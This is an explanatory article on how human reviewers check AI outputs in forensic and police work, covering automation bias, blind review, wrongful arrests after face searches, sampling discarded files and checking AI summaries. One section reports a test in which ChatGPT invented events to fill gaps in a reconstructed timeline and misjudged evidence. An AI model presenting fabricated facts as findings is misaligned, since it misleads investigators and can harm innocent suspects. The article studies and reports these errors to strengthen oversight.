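Sensitivity measures how well people tell matches from non-matches. The criterion measures how much resemblance they require before saying "same", and a lower value means they say it more readily. Under the "same" label, the hit rate (H) was 0.72 and the false alarm rate (F) was 0.25, from which Howard and colleagues calculated a sensitivity of 1.24 and a criterion of 0.05. Under the "different" label, H was 0.66 and F was 0.17, with a sensitivity of 1.38 and a criterion of 0.27. Only the difference in criterion exceeded the margin of error.

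The volunteers therefore saw the faces about as well as before but accepted less resemblance as proof. A supervisor who responds to a false match by telling reviewers to look harder would not be correcting that lower standard. The effect also seems to grow when faces are harder to compare. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the algorithm's answer influenced people more when masks covered part of the faces. A poor shop-camera image may make a reviewer similarly open to suggestion.

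An accurate tool can still improve people's results. In the first of five experiments in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) showed 53 people the answers of a simulated system that was right 97.6 per cent of the time. The participants' accuracy rose from 75.5 per cent unaided to 83.5 per cent. They would have done much better by copying every answer, but then nobody would have been checking the system. Instead, they accepted some of its errors and overruled many of its correct answers.

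In the last experiment, Carragher and Hancock made the system err only on pairs that at least about 90 per cent of people had judged correctly without help. They expected participants to correct these obvious mistakes and beat the system. Instead, participants were 82.9 per cent accurate, compared with 90.5 per cent for the system, and did worse on the mislabelled pairs than people had done without help. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) again found that the average person was less accurate than the aid, although a few of their 160 participants reached 100 per cent.

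### Case information

Facts about a suspect can also influence a comparison. Contextual bias occurs when information that should be irrelevant, such as a criminal record, affects a judgement. Face search systems may display this information next to each candidate. In another part of their experiment, Stewart and Kukucka replaced the scores with randomly assigned biographies. One candidate had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison during the robbery, and one had served in the US Coast Guard.

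This time the final choices did change. Of the 84 participants who picked somebody, 51.2 per cent chose the man with the convictions, 22.6 per cent chose the man from the Coast Guard, and 26.2 per cent chose the prisoner, who could not have done it. Stewart and Kukucka suspect some participants noticed that he had been in prison but not when. However, the biographies may not be more powerful than the scores. All the faces in this task were Black, all those in the other task were White, and most participants were White. People find faces of another race harder to match, which could have left participants more open to influence in this task.

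Experts are susceptible too. Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up* recounts an early test in which five fingerprint experts re-examined prints from their own old cases, this time with different case information. They did not know that these prints were the test, and most reached a different conclusion from their original one. Stewart and Kukucka report that researchers have found similar effects in many other forensic fields, including digital forensics. In 2015 the US National Commission on Forensic Science urged examiners to base their conclusions on the physical evidence alone, not on other evidence in the case.

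An obvious objection to hiding such information is that it can help. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which contextual information improved the performance of professional radiologists. But a radiologist has to reach the best diagnosis from everything known about the patient, whereas a fingerprint examiner answers a narrower question, and a detective or a court then combines that answer with the other evidence. If a suspect's record has already swayed the examiner towards a match in a doubtful comparison, the court will count the record twice. Stewart and Kukucka add that an examiner who reaches the right answer this way has contributed no expertise to it, though the court will assume they have.

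### Whether experience protects a reviewer

Most people in the face experiments had no professional experience, and specialists might resist suggestion better. The peer reviewer of Stewart and Kukucka's paper pointed out that forensic facial examiners compare faces feature by feature, often over long periods, and make more cautious decisions than untrained people. That caution should prevent some false matches, but examiners may still be open to suggestion. Stewart and Kukucka cite one study that compared professionals and novices directly, where information about the case influenced experienced crime scene investigators as much as it influenced students.

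Job title is a poor guide to skill. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* reports that passport officers who checked about 60 candidate lists a day did no better than untrained students on a realistic test, with errors on about half the lists.

In a newer test with professionals, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a grade of 5 out of 10. The teachers could work out the right grade, 8 in one version and 2 in the other, from a list showing which of the pupil's five answers were correct. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had. When the grade was too harsh, teachers told it came from an AI ended up 22 per cent further from the right grade than those told it came from a colleague. When it was too lenient, the label made no significant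 difference.

The teachers' reasons are unclear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to a belief that the AI grader was more competent, but they also report that teachers rated it as less able than the human grader in both versions. The result also doesn't show that reviewers defer more to AI in general, since Howard and colleagues found that labels from humans and computers had almost equal effects. Marking schoolwork also differs greatly from comparing fingerprints. The relevant finding for forensic work is that qualified people left visible errors partly uncorrected, even though the page gave them the means to correct them.

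The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study made a different mistake. They gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, so on average the predictions did not improve their performance. Two readings of one image are rarely independent. If an unusual hairline makes two men look alike to both the software and the examiner, that agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears. Testing professional facial examiners on the same candidate lists with and without scores would tell us more about police work, and Stewart and Kukucka call for research on how training and experience affect these biases.

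### The order of work

The procedure that counters these effects comes from linear sequential unmasking, a method that controls the order in which a forensic examiner receives information. Stewart and Kukucka recommend the expanded version that Dror and Kukucka published in 2021. Under it, examiners never see information that is irrelevant to their decision. They receive information that is relevant but potentially biasing as late as possible, and keep a record of it. For a candidate list, the work could go as follows:

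1. A colleague, or the software itself, withholds the scores and personal details and shuffles the candidates.
2. The reviewer examines the unknown face or fingerprint alone and writes down its features, including any areas too unclear to use.
3. The reviewer records a provisional judgement on whether the item is good enough to compare, and on what would rule a candidate out.
4. The reviewer compares the item with the candidates and records a conclusion and a level of confidence for each. "None of them" and "cannot tell" are acceptable conclusions.
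5. The colleague reveals the AI's ranking and scores.
6. The reviewer records any change of mind and the feature of the evidence that justifies it, leaving the earlier entry in place.

The reviewer starts with the unknown item because seeing a comparison image first can change how it looks. Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim, in *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, found that examiners were more likely to call a crime-scene mark suitable for comparison when they saw it beside a non-matching print than when they saw it alone. The same probably happens with faces. Suppose a still shows a dark line on a man's cheek that could be a scar or a shadow. A reviewer who has just seen a candidate with a scar will be inclined to see a scar. If the reviewer has already written "dark line, possibly shadow", it is harder to count the line as a matching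 feature later.

Researchers disagree about how to display the candidates. Stewart and Kukucka advise showing them one at a time, by analogy with eyewitness line-ups, so that the reviewer doesn't just choose the closest match in the group. Naser and colleagues found that people did better with a grid, where they were right 67 per cent of the time, than with single faces, where they were right 57 per cent of the time. Their participants had to memorise the face first, although they could call it up again for comparison, so the result may not apply to an examiner who has both images in view throughout. An agency could reasonably use either layout, provided it tells reviewers that the right person may not be among the candidates.

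The same order works for other tools with some adaptation. To check software that flags images of weapons, an examiner could classify a mix of flagged and unflagged images with the flags hidden. To check an interview summary, the reviewer would have to note the main points from the recording or transcript before opening the AI's version, which would take up most of the time the AI saved.

Even if the scores are hidden and the list of twenty faces is shuffled, the reviewer still knows that software chose those faces for their resemblance to the culprit, and anyone the software left off the list is still missing.

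### What deciding first achieves, and what it costs

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested 129 members of the public. Participants saw two faces for two to ten seconds and recorded whether they belonged to the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated system that was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and gave a final answer. Average accuracy rose from 65.3 per cent for the first answers to 78.9 per cent for the final ones.

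Accuracy fell on the six pairs that the system got wrong. Participants switched from a correct answer to the system's wrong one in 33 per cent of the cases where they had called their first answer a guess, 15.4 per cent where they had chosen "probably" and 6.7 per cent where they had chosen "definitely". Deciding first therefore didn't stop people from deferring to the system, particularly when they were unsure. The experiment had no group that saw the system's answer from the start, so it can't show whether deciding first reduced deference. Participants also could no longer see the faces when they revised their answers, whereas a forensic examiner could look again.

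More certainly, the procedure preserves the examiner's first answer. Otherwise, the file would show only that the examiner and the software agreed. A supervisor can now see when an examiner guessed "different people", saw the software's answer and changed to "same person" without pointing to any new feature. Such a change is a reason to treat the match as the software's opinion alone.

A reviewer's independent first answer may also be more useful than a revised one. Carragher and Hancock describe earlier research in which a weighted average of independent judgements by people and algorithms gave better results than either alone. People who saw the algorithm's answer before giving their own did not achieve that gain. An agency could therefore keep the two judgements separate and have a third person combine them, although it would need to know how accurate each source is to weight them properly.

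None of these experiments measured how much time the procedure would add to casework. Their average durations give only a very rough idea. Hua and colleagues' participants took about 16 seconds per pair to give two answers, and Carragher and Hancock's took about 6 seconds to give one. Those figures include time spent reading the instructions, and the tests used different faces and answer scales, so the second answer accounts for only part of the difference. In a laboratory, most of the extra time would be spent writing notes and having a colleague control the information. An agency could reserve the full procedure for outputs that might lead to an arrest or clear a suspect. For all other outputs, it could set its software to hide scores by default, which would take reviewers no extra time.

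### Adding a second reviewer

Many agencies respond to the risk of error by adding a second reviewer, and EU law requires two people for some biometric identifications. How much this helps depends on whether the second reviewer knows the first one's conclusion. Suppose a tool produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong, and the first reviewer catches 70 per cent of the errors, leaving 60. If the second reviewer works blind, is equally skilled and errs independently of the first, they will catch 70 per cent of those 60, leaving 18. If the second reviewer instead sees the first one's conclusion and for that reason catches only 10 per cent of the remaining errors, 54 will be left.

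The 10 per cent is an assumption, but the direction of the effect is realistic. Howard and colleagues' volunteers moved towards another person's answer about as much as towards a computer's, even though more of them said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces. An agency can easily spoil a blind check by accident. The second reviewer can infer the first examiner's conclusion if the form already has that examiner's signature on it, or if only accepted matches go to a second reviewer. To avoid this, the agency can also send rejected outputs, mixed in with the accepted ones.

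Even properly blind reviewers can miss the same errors, because some items are hard for everyone. Suppose 150 of the 200 errors are easy and 50 are hard, and each reviewer catches 90 per cent of the easy ones but only 10 per cent of the hard ones. The first reviewer finds 135 easy errors and 5 hard ones, which is still 70 per cent overall, and misses 15 easy errors and 45 hard ones. Of those 60, the second reviewer misses an average of 1.5 easy errors and 40.5 hard ones, leaving 42.

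| Arrangement | Wrong outputs remaining, of 200 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60 |
| Second reviewer sees the first conclusion | 54 |
| Blind second reviewer, some errors hard for both | 42 |
| Blind second reviewer, all errors equally hard | 18 |

In general, if N outputs are wrong and the chance c of catching an error varies from item to item, two blind reviewers of equal skill leave:

N × [(1 − average c)² + variance of c]

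Here the first part gives 18, and the variance of 0.12 adds 24. The more the errors differ in how hard they are to catch, the less a second reviewer contributes.

Some pairs of faces are much harder to judge than others. In Carragher and Hancock's data, unaided people were right about three-quarters of the time on average. If every pair were equally difficult, two people working separately would both be wrong about 6 per cent of the time. But for one pair showing two different people, only 34.6 per cent of participants answered correctly. Two such reviewers working separately would both call it a match about 43 per cent of the time. These participants were members of the public, and trained examiners might find other pairs difficult, but face search software is likely to supply pairs of different people who look alike because it selects for resemblance. For such pairs, a second reviewer is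 less useful than a different kind of evidence, such as a record of where the suspect was.

### When reviewers disagree

The value of a second review also depends on what happens when the reviewers disagree. In the earlier, simpler case, all errors are equally hard to catch. If both reviewers examine all 10,000 outputs and each wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the 9,800 correct ones, they will disagree about 1,015 outputs, of which only 84 are wrong. Whoever settles the disagreements will soon notice that most are false alarms, and may start approving the disputed outputs without checking them carefully.

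Rank makes this worse. If the first reviewer is senior and always prevails, 60 wrong outputs get through: the 18 that both reviewers accepted and the 42 that only the junior reviewer rejected. The agency has then paid for a second review that adds no protection. If either reviewer can block an output, only 18 wrong outputs get through, but the reviewers also block about 956 correct ones.

For a match that could lead to an arrest, this is usually acceptable, because detectives can look for other evidence in the meantime. When a tool marks a file to be discarded as irrelevant, the cautious course is to keep the file until someone has resolved the disagreement. In both cases, the agency should choose the default that avoids whichever mistake would be harder to undo.

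Few experiments have tested how best to resolve the disagreement, but the findings on bias suggest some rules. Both reviewers should finalise their notes before they talk. They can then identify the feature they disagree about and return to the original image, without either having to defend a conclusion. If they still disagree, a third examiner should make a fresh comparison without knowing what the others concluded or which of them is senior. That examiner should also receive some undisputed items, because an examiner who receives only disputed ones can tell that each is doubtful.

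The AI should not have the casting vote, because its answer is under review. The agency should not press the reviewers to agree, either. Carragher and Hancock cite research in which the average of many people's separate judgements of faces was more accurate than the best individuals, an advantage that depends on people not having influenced each other. If the third comparison does not resolve the disagreement, the agency should report the result as "inconclusive" and disclose the disagreement. If discussion produces agreement, the file should still contain both original conclusions, because a court told only that two examiners agreed would assume that each had reached the answer alone.

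## Checking an AI output against its source

Reviewers can catch only the errors that show up in the material in front of them, however carefully they work. To find out whether an AI output is correct, someone has to check it against its source, such as the original footage, the files the software set aside, the recording of an interview or the chart from a DNA instrument. Casey and colleagues call the examiner's responsibility to validate results "non-delegable", which means the examiner may not pass a doubtful output to a lawyer or judge and leave them to decide whether it is reliable.

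### Which picture went into the face search

A candidate from a face search is only a lead. The reviewer should begin by checking the search: which image the operator submitted, whether it shows the person who committed the crime, which database the software searched, how many candidates it returned, and where this one ranked.

In the case of Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, detectives investigating bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, guessed wrong about which image the operator had used. Police in nearby West Fargo, who had a similar case, ran suspects' fake IDs through face search software, which produced Lipps as a lead. Fargo's police chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, said his detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance photos, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). He pointed out that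 someone who uses a fake ID isn't necessarily the person pictured on it. The software could have matched the ID photo correctly and still led police to the wrong woman.

One email to West Fargo police would have settled the question. KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy* reports that other people came to the attention of Fargo police when they finally submitted the surveillance photos in March 2026. West Fargo police had the same lead but charged nobody because their detectives did not think they had enough evidence.

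Lipps spent more than five months in custody. According to her lawsuit, she spent some of that time resolving alleged probation violations in Tennessee unrelated to the fraud. She is seeking $10 million. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026) reports that the city denies all her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case.

A genuine surveillance image may show someone other than the suspect. Software correctly identified Jason Vernau, a Miami entrepreneur, as the man in a bank's video, but the bank's investigator had sent police the wrong clip, which showed Vernau cashing a legitimate cheque for $1,500. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reports that Vernau spent three days in jail and that police never checked his bank accounts or the time of the transaction.

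If the image does show the culprit, the next check is whether it is good enough to search with. Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, is suing over his arrest in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks. The details come from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on his behalf, and remain allegations. Dillon's lawyers say that an officer used his phone to photograph a computer screen showing the restaurant's footage, and they believe those photographs were used in the facial recognition search. The face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. A sheriff's sergeant then reported a "93% match on facial features", allegedly without saying how many other candidates the software had returned or what their scores were.

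If the original video still exists, a reviewer who receives a result like that can have someone export the best frame and run the search again. If no usable frame exists, the reviewer can reject the search. If nobody can say how the operator ran the search, the candidate's name is about as useful as an anonymous tip.

### Differences and corroboration

The next step is to compare the faces for differences as well as likenesses, because one permanent difference can rule the candidate out. Dillon says he told the investigating officer by phone that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports Lipps's allegation that she differed from the woman on the surveillance video in build, facial features and tattoos. Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, cite other differences in known wrongful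 arrests. Michael Oliver had full sleeves of tattoos, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect.

Two photographs of the same person can differ because people gain weight and grow beards, and lenses distort faces. The reviewer should therefore find out when each photograph was taken and write down why a difference does or doesn't matter. If the image is too blurred to show a scar as long as Dillon's, the missing scar doesn't rule him out, but the image is also too blurred to support much confidence in the resemblance.

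If the comparison doesn't rule out the candidate, the next step is corroboration, which police can look for in phone location data, bank records, work rosters, travel bookings or physical evidence from the scene. In the Lipps case, bank records provided this check, but Lipps and her lawyer produced them, months after the arrest. In the Dillon case, the culprit appeared to have ordered his food online or through an app, which would normally leave a record of a payment method, phone number or email address. Dillon's lawyers believe that police never asked McDonald's for that record.

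These sources vary in strength, and a reviewer should ask how often each would give the same result for an innocent person. Dillon's lawyers say the officer requested a search of number-plate readers for Dillon's two vehicles, and that the search found neither in the county on the day of the crime or the days on either side. If the readers would have recorded one of the vehicles 60 per cent of the time had he driven there, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 ÷ 1. That would lower a 50 per cent suspicion to about 29 per cent, which is useful but far from conclusive. The restaurant manager's statement that the culprit was a "regular customer" counts for more, because few people are regulars at a restaurant 300 miles away.

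Dillon's lawyers say the warrant application did not mention either fact or his denial. If so, police had done some of the checking but left out the results that went against their case. A reviewer should therefore ask to see every search made on a candidate, including those that found nothing.

Corroboration also gets harder with time. St. Louis police first approached Christopher Gatlin, another man they found through a face search, eight months after the assault they suspected him of. He told The Washington Post that he thought he had been at home with his family that day but couldn't be sure. A candidate's inability to account for an ordinary day that long ago is not evidence of guilt.

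### Why a photo line-up repeats the search

Police often try to confirm a candidate in one of two ways that only appear independent. An officer may take a second look at the photographs, as in the Williams and Choudhury cases, or show a witness a line-up that includes the candidate.

A photo line-up mixes the suspect's picture with fillers, which are pictures of people police know to be innocent. *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?* explains that choosing a filler is a relatively harmless error, because nobody will arrest the filler. Good fillers therefore protect an innocent suspect by attracting some of the mistaken choices. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* points out that a line-up loses this protection if the suspect stands out.

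A face search makes an innocent suspect stand out in a lineup, but the effect is hard to notice. The software returns someone who looks like the culprit, and police then pick fillers who resemble that person or fit the witness's description. The fillers may look plausible, but the suspect will usually be closest to the face the witness remembers. Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies eyewitness error, told The Washington Post that police may in effect trick the witness: "Of course they're going to pick him."

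Invented figures show how much an innocent suspect's resemblance to the culprit matters. Suppose a witness looking at six photographs picks the culprit 60 per cent of the time if he is there, and picks somebody 60 per cent of the time if he isn't. An innocent suspect who looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do will be picked in a sixth of those mistaken choices, or 10 per cent of the time. The witness's choice of the suspect then has a likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 10, or 6. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike who is picked 50 per cent of the time, the ratio is 60 ÷ 50, or 1.2, and the choice is almost worthless as evidence.

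In the Dillon case, the witness was the restaurant manager, who allegedly saw the line-up more than two months after the incident and wrote that she was "100% percent sure" of her choice. Police say they did not rely on the software alone. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that two witnesses picked Dillon, although his complaint describes only the manager. A second witness would add little, because the resemblance that misled the first could also mislead the second.

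Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that involved a line-up after a face search, out of the fourteen known in April 2026. Nobody knows how many such line-ups led police to the right person, so this isn't an error rate. Detroit police can no longer request a warrant based only on a face search and a line-up, and Indiana has a similar law. Other police forces can adopt the same rule and find corroborating evidence before showing a witness anything.

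### Why "lead only" policies fail

Almost everyone involved in the Dillon case accepts that a face search is only a lead. The Jacksonville sheriff, whose office ran the search, said he would "probably kick you out of my office" if you brought him a hit as probable cause. ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology* (2026) quotes the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs Florida's shared face search system, as saying that results are "never 'matches'". Jacksonville Beach police had a written order to the same effect, but Dillon's lawyers complain that it did not explain what counted as corroboration.

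The Washington Post's review suggests this is a common problem. Its reporters identified 75 US police departments that used face searches, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. Records from 17 of those departments weren't detailed enough to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the result. Fifteen of the other 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. This figure counts departments rather than arrests, so it doesn't show how often officers skip the check. Departments that keep and share detailed records also may not be typical.

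Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* concludes from the review that the fault usually lies with police, not the software. That conclusion fits the case of Vernau, whom the software identified correctly, better than that of Dillon, whom it misidentified. In both cases, the same piece of police work would have prevented the arrest.

The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026) is more specific than most policies. It directs officers to submit all images of the unknown person and to document how they substantiated an identity, for example through interviews, phone data or bank records. A supervisor must review the case before it goes to a prosecutor. If officers had followed these rules in 2025, they would probably have found the bank records that cleared Lipps. But the wording encourages officers to record evidence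 in favour of an identification, and they could comply without mentioning a search that found nothing. The policy also doesn't specify whether a line-up counts as independent evidence.

The finished file often shows that officers skipped the check. They may have written "match" or "identified" without explaining how, as in the complaint against Gatlin, which said only that he "has been identified". They may have described similarities but no differences, or recorded only a line-up between the search and the arrest. The Washington Post found one police report that called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

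### Searching the discarded pile

When a classifier sorts seized files, the examiner should open every flagged file that may become evidence. The discarded files are usually too numerous to open, but examining a random sample of them gives an upper limit on how many relevant files they contain.

Take a phone and a laptop that hold 100,000 files between them. The classifier flags 5,000, and the examiner opens 300 of the other 95,000, chosen at random, and finds nothing relevant. If p is the share of relevant files in the discarded pile, the chance of drawing n files and finding none is about (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of p for which that chance is 5 per cent:

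(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

With n = 300, p is about 1 per cent, so the classifier may have missed as many as 950 relevant files. If it had missed more, a sample of this size would contain at least one of them more than 95 per cent of the time.

| Files sampled, none relevant | Upper limit on share missed | Relevant files that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0 per cent | about 950 |
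| 1,000 | 0.3 per cent | about 285 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | about 95 |

Whether 950 is a lot depends on how many relevant files the classifier found. If 2,000 of the 5,000 flagged files proved relevant, the classifier may have found as few as 2,000 of 2,950 relevant files, or 68 per cent. "We sampled the remainder and found nothing" would be true, but it would make the search look much more complete to a court.

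If the sample does contain a relevant file, adding it to the evidence isn't enough to close the check, because one relevant file in 300 suggests that about 320 remain, and the upper limit rises to about 1,500. The sensible response is to lower the classifier's threshold so it flags more files, or to find out what kind of file it missed and search for others like it.

The calculation assumes that the sample is random and that the examiner recognises every relevant file in it. The first 300 files in a folder are not a random sample, and they may all be system icons. If the examiner overlooks one relevant file in five, the limit rises from 950 to nearly 1,200. The examiner should also list separately any files that the software couldn't read, such as encrypted archives and damaged videos, because the software hasn't classified them as irrelevant and they need a different tool.

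Random sampling is almost useless for finding one particular file. If a discarded pile of about 100,000 files contains one photograph of the murder weapon, a sample of 300 has about a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. To find it, the examiner needs a targeted search, perhaps of every image taken in the week of the killing, regardless of how the classifier labelled it.

### Tracing a summary to the recording

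A summary needs two passes, one for invented facts and one for omitted ones. In the first, the reviewer breaks the summary into separate factual statements and traces each to a message, a timestamp or a passage in the recording. In the second, the reviewer goes through the whole source and looks for anything important that the summary left out.

Here is an invented summary of an eleven-minute interview with a neighbour after a burglary: "The witness heard glass break at about 10.40 pm. She looked out and saw a man in a grey hooded top run from number 14 towards the bus stop, carrying a bag. She did not see his face."

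| Statement in the summary | Place in the recording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| She heard glass break at about 10.40 pm | 02:10 | Supported |
| A man in a grey hooded top ran from number 14 towards the bus stop | 03:25 | Supported |
| He was carrying a bag | None | False; delete |
| She did not see his face | 05:50 | Supported |

The mention of a bag could be a serious error, because an officer might treat a man stopped nearby with a rucksack as fitting the description. Once the reviewer has deleted it, every statement in the summary is accurate. But the summary leaves out that the witness mentions at 08:15 that she had already taken out her contact lenses, which makes the colour of the top, and perhaps even the house number, much less certain. The reviewer could complete the table perfectly without finding this omission.

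On the first pass, the reviewer should trace statements to the recording itself if software also produced the transcript, because a mishearing in the transcript will reappear in the summary, and the transcript will then seem to confirm the summary. If the tool supplies its own references, the reviewer has to open them, because a link can lead to a genuine message that doesn't support the statement. Checking small words also helps, because "I think it was grey" easily becomes "it was grey", and "he said he hadn't" can lose its negative. In chat logs, a time may be off by several hours because the phone stored it in a different time zone.

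The method is the same for a draft report, except that the reviewer also has to trace each conclusion to the findings that support it. If a reviewer approves the summary of a ninety-minute recording four minutes after the tool produced it, that is a clear sign that nobody did the second pass. A long run of summaries that a reviewer approved without changing a word is also a clear sign of this.

### What language models get wrong in forensic tasks

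Published tests are a better guide to the kinds of error to expect than to how often they occur. Sudhakaran and Kshetri (2026), in *AI Agents vs. Human Investigators*, gave ChatGPT a set of forensic tasks and had investigators in their laboratory check its answers. The tasks included analysing twenty memory dumps (copies of a computer's working memory), ten from infected machines and ten from clean ones.

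ChatGPT produced a fifteen-page report that flagged several harmless system processes as malicious. It sometimes named someone based on details the sender could have forged when asked to identify an attacker from an email's header. It invented events to fill the gaps when asked to reconstruct a user's activity from incomplete Android memory images. It also accepted a deepfake video as authentic.

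The investigators avoided these errors by consulting evidence outside the AI's answer. They compared the digital fingerprints of suspicious files with databases of known malware and looked at which program had started each process. They tested the email for signs of forgery and concluded that the header alone could not identify the sender. They did not fill the gaps in the Android timeline. A reviewer can quickly check for such gaps, because a complete timeline from a damaged or partial source is suspicious in itself.

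Sudhakaran and Kshetri tried only 20 cases or prompts, which is too few to establish an error rate, although they present the work as reliability testing. A tool that made no mistakes in 20 cases could still have a true error rate of up to 14 per cent, by the formula for the discarded pile. Their request for the memory analysis was also very general: "can you analyze the dump with volatility as a forensic investigator". (Volatility is a standard program for examining memory.) A more specific request, or a newer model, might do much better. To find the error rate for its own work, an agency has to test its own tool with its own instructions.

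### Inputs, settings and range in interpretive software

When software calculates a DNA likelihood ratio, a reviewer can't trace a sentence to its source or check a sample from a larger set of results. Running the software again with the same inputs mainly confirms the arithmetic, and serious errors are more likely to lie in the analyst's inputs.

The reviewer first confirms that the program compared the right sample with the right person's profile, because a mislabelled file can lead to a correct calculation about the wrong person. The reviewer then checks the settings: the number of contributors, the signal height below which the program ignores a peak as noise, and the population data it uses to estimate how common each DNA type is. The reviewer should judge the number of contributors from the chart and compare it with the analyst's figure.

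If the chart could reasonably show three or four people, the reviewer can ask for a calculation under each assumption. Suppose the ratio is 10,000 with three contributors and 40 with four. The strength of the evidence would depend mostly on a judgement the analyst made before starting the program. The report should give both figures and explain the choice. If the two ratios are similar, uncertainty about the number of contributors matters little.

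Finally, the reviewer checks whether the case falls within the range the laboratory has validated. A laboratory that has tested the program only on mixtures of up to three people, with a minimum amount of DNA, doesn't know how well the program handles a faint mixture of five. The laboratory can decline to report a ratio, send the data to a laboratory whose validation covers such mixtures, or extend its own validation first. It should not report the ratio with a general warning about complex samples, because readers will remember the ratio. If a file gives a ratio without the assumed number of contributors, or if the laboratory uses default settings in every case without explanation, that suggests nobody made these checks.

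### When a sample is enough

Full checking can take as long as doing the work without AI, so an agency has to decide where it is worth the cost. In principle, a check pays for itself when:

chance the output is wrong × chance the check catches it × harm avoided > cost of the check

Suppose that 5 per cent of interview summaries contain a serious error, and that a full check takes an hour and a half and catches 80 per cent of those errors. Checking then catches a serious error in 4 per cent of summaries, or one for every 37.5 hours of work, so it is worthwhile if an undetected error would do more harm than losing that much working time. An error in a summary that helps a detective decide which of sixty interviews to read first will rarely do that much harm, because the detective will read the interview anyway. The same error could easily do that much harm if the summary were used in an application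 for an arrest warrant.

Sampling suits outputs that only set the order of work, provided that somebody will see the source before relying on the output. Any output that someone will use on its own to arrest, charge, clear or testify against a person needs a full check. So does any decision to delete or return material that police can't recover later. A long draft may fall in between, in which case the reviewer can trace every statement about identity, time, place and admissions to the source, and check a sample of the background statements.

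Checking a sample helps estimate the error rate of a batch, but it doesn't show whether any particular unchecked item is correct. If an agency checks 300 summaries and finds no errors, up to 1 per cent of the rest may still be wrong, or about 100 summaries in a batch of 10,000. The agency should also decide in advance how many errors will trigger a full check of the batch. Otherwise, when reviewers find an invented bag or a missing pair of contact lenses in the sample, they will be tempted to correct that one summary and release the others.

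## Training, fatigue and pressure to accept

Checking an output against its source takes skill and time, and both depend largely on the reviewer's managers. They decide who reviews the outputs, what training reviewers get, how many outputs arrive in a shift, and what happens to someone who rejects one. In bad conditions, even a capable examiner can end up signing off on whatever the tool produces. Psychologists have measured some of these conditions, mostly in studies of face and fingerprint comparison, and practitioners have described others from experience.

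### What experience and courses add

Australian passport officers with years of practice did no better than untrained students at checking candidate lists. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, 24 officers each checked 180 lists of eight faces selected by their office's software, with up to 18 seconds per list. The right person was in half the lists. The officers got 48.1 per cent of the lists right, and 48 untrained students got 47.6 per cent. The officers had been in the job for eight years on average, but length of service made no difference to their accuracy.

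Seven specialist examiners, who investigate suspected passport fraud, did much better, at 69.1 per cent. They picked a wrong face less often than the other groups, but were just as likely as those groups to say the right face was absent when it was in the list. Specialists may therefore protect better against false matches than against missed ones. The study can't show that training caused the better results, since the examiners may already have been good with faces or may have learnt from working alongside each other.

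In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed someone else. Some officers were very accurate, but neither experience nor training predicted which ones.

Forensic specialists have done well in other tests. Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) describes a face comparison test in which students erred more than 30 per cent of the time on average, and professional groups less than 10 per cent. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it the first study to measure the accuracy of professional forensic facial examiners under conditions that apply to real casework. An agency can't assume these results apply to a detective who checks a candidate list between other tasks.

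Agencies usually prepare facial image reviewers with short courses. In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) reviewed eleven courses used by police, passport and border agencies, all of which taught basic facial anatomy and feature-by-feature comparison. They then tested 152 novices and 236 practitioners before and after four representative courses. Nobody had previously checked whether these courses improved accuracy, and psychologists now cite the study as evidence that training does little for face matching. An agency therefore also needs to test what its reviewers can do, because a certificate is only evidence that they attended a course.

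Selecting reviewers with a test may work better than training whoever holds the post. In *Error Rates*, individual passport staff scored from 20 to 85 per cent, and the paper proposes selecting reviewers by their performance on a simulation of their daily work. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* describes a test of this kind, with two versions that each use 80 passport application photographs.

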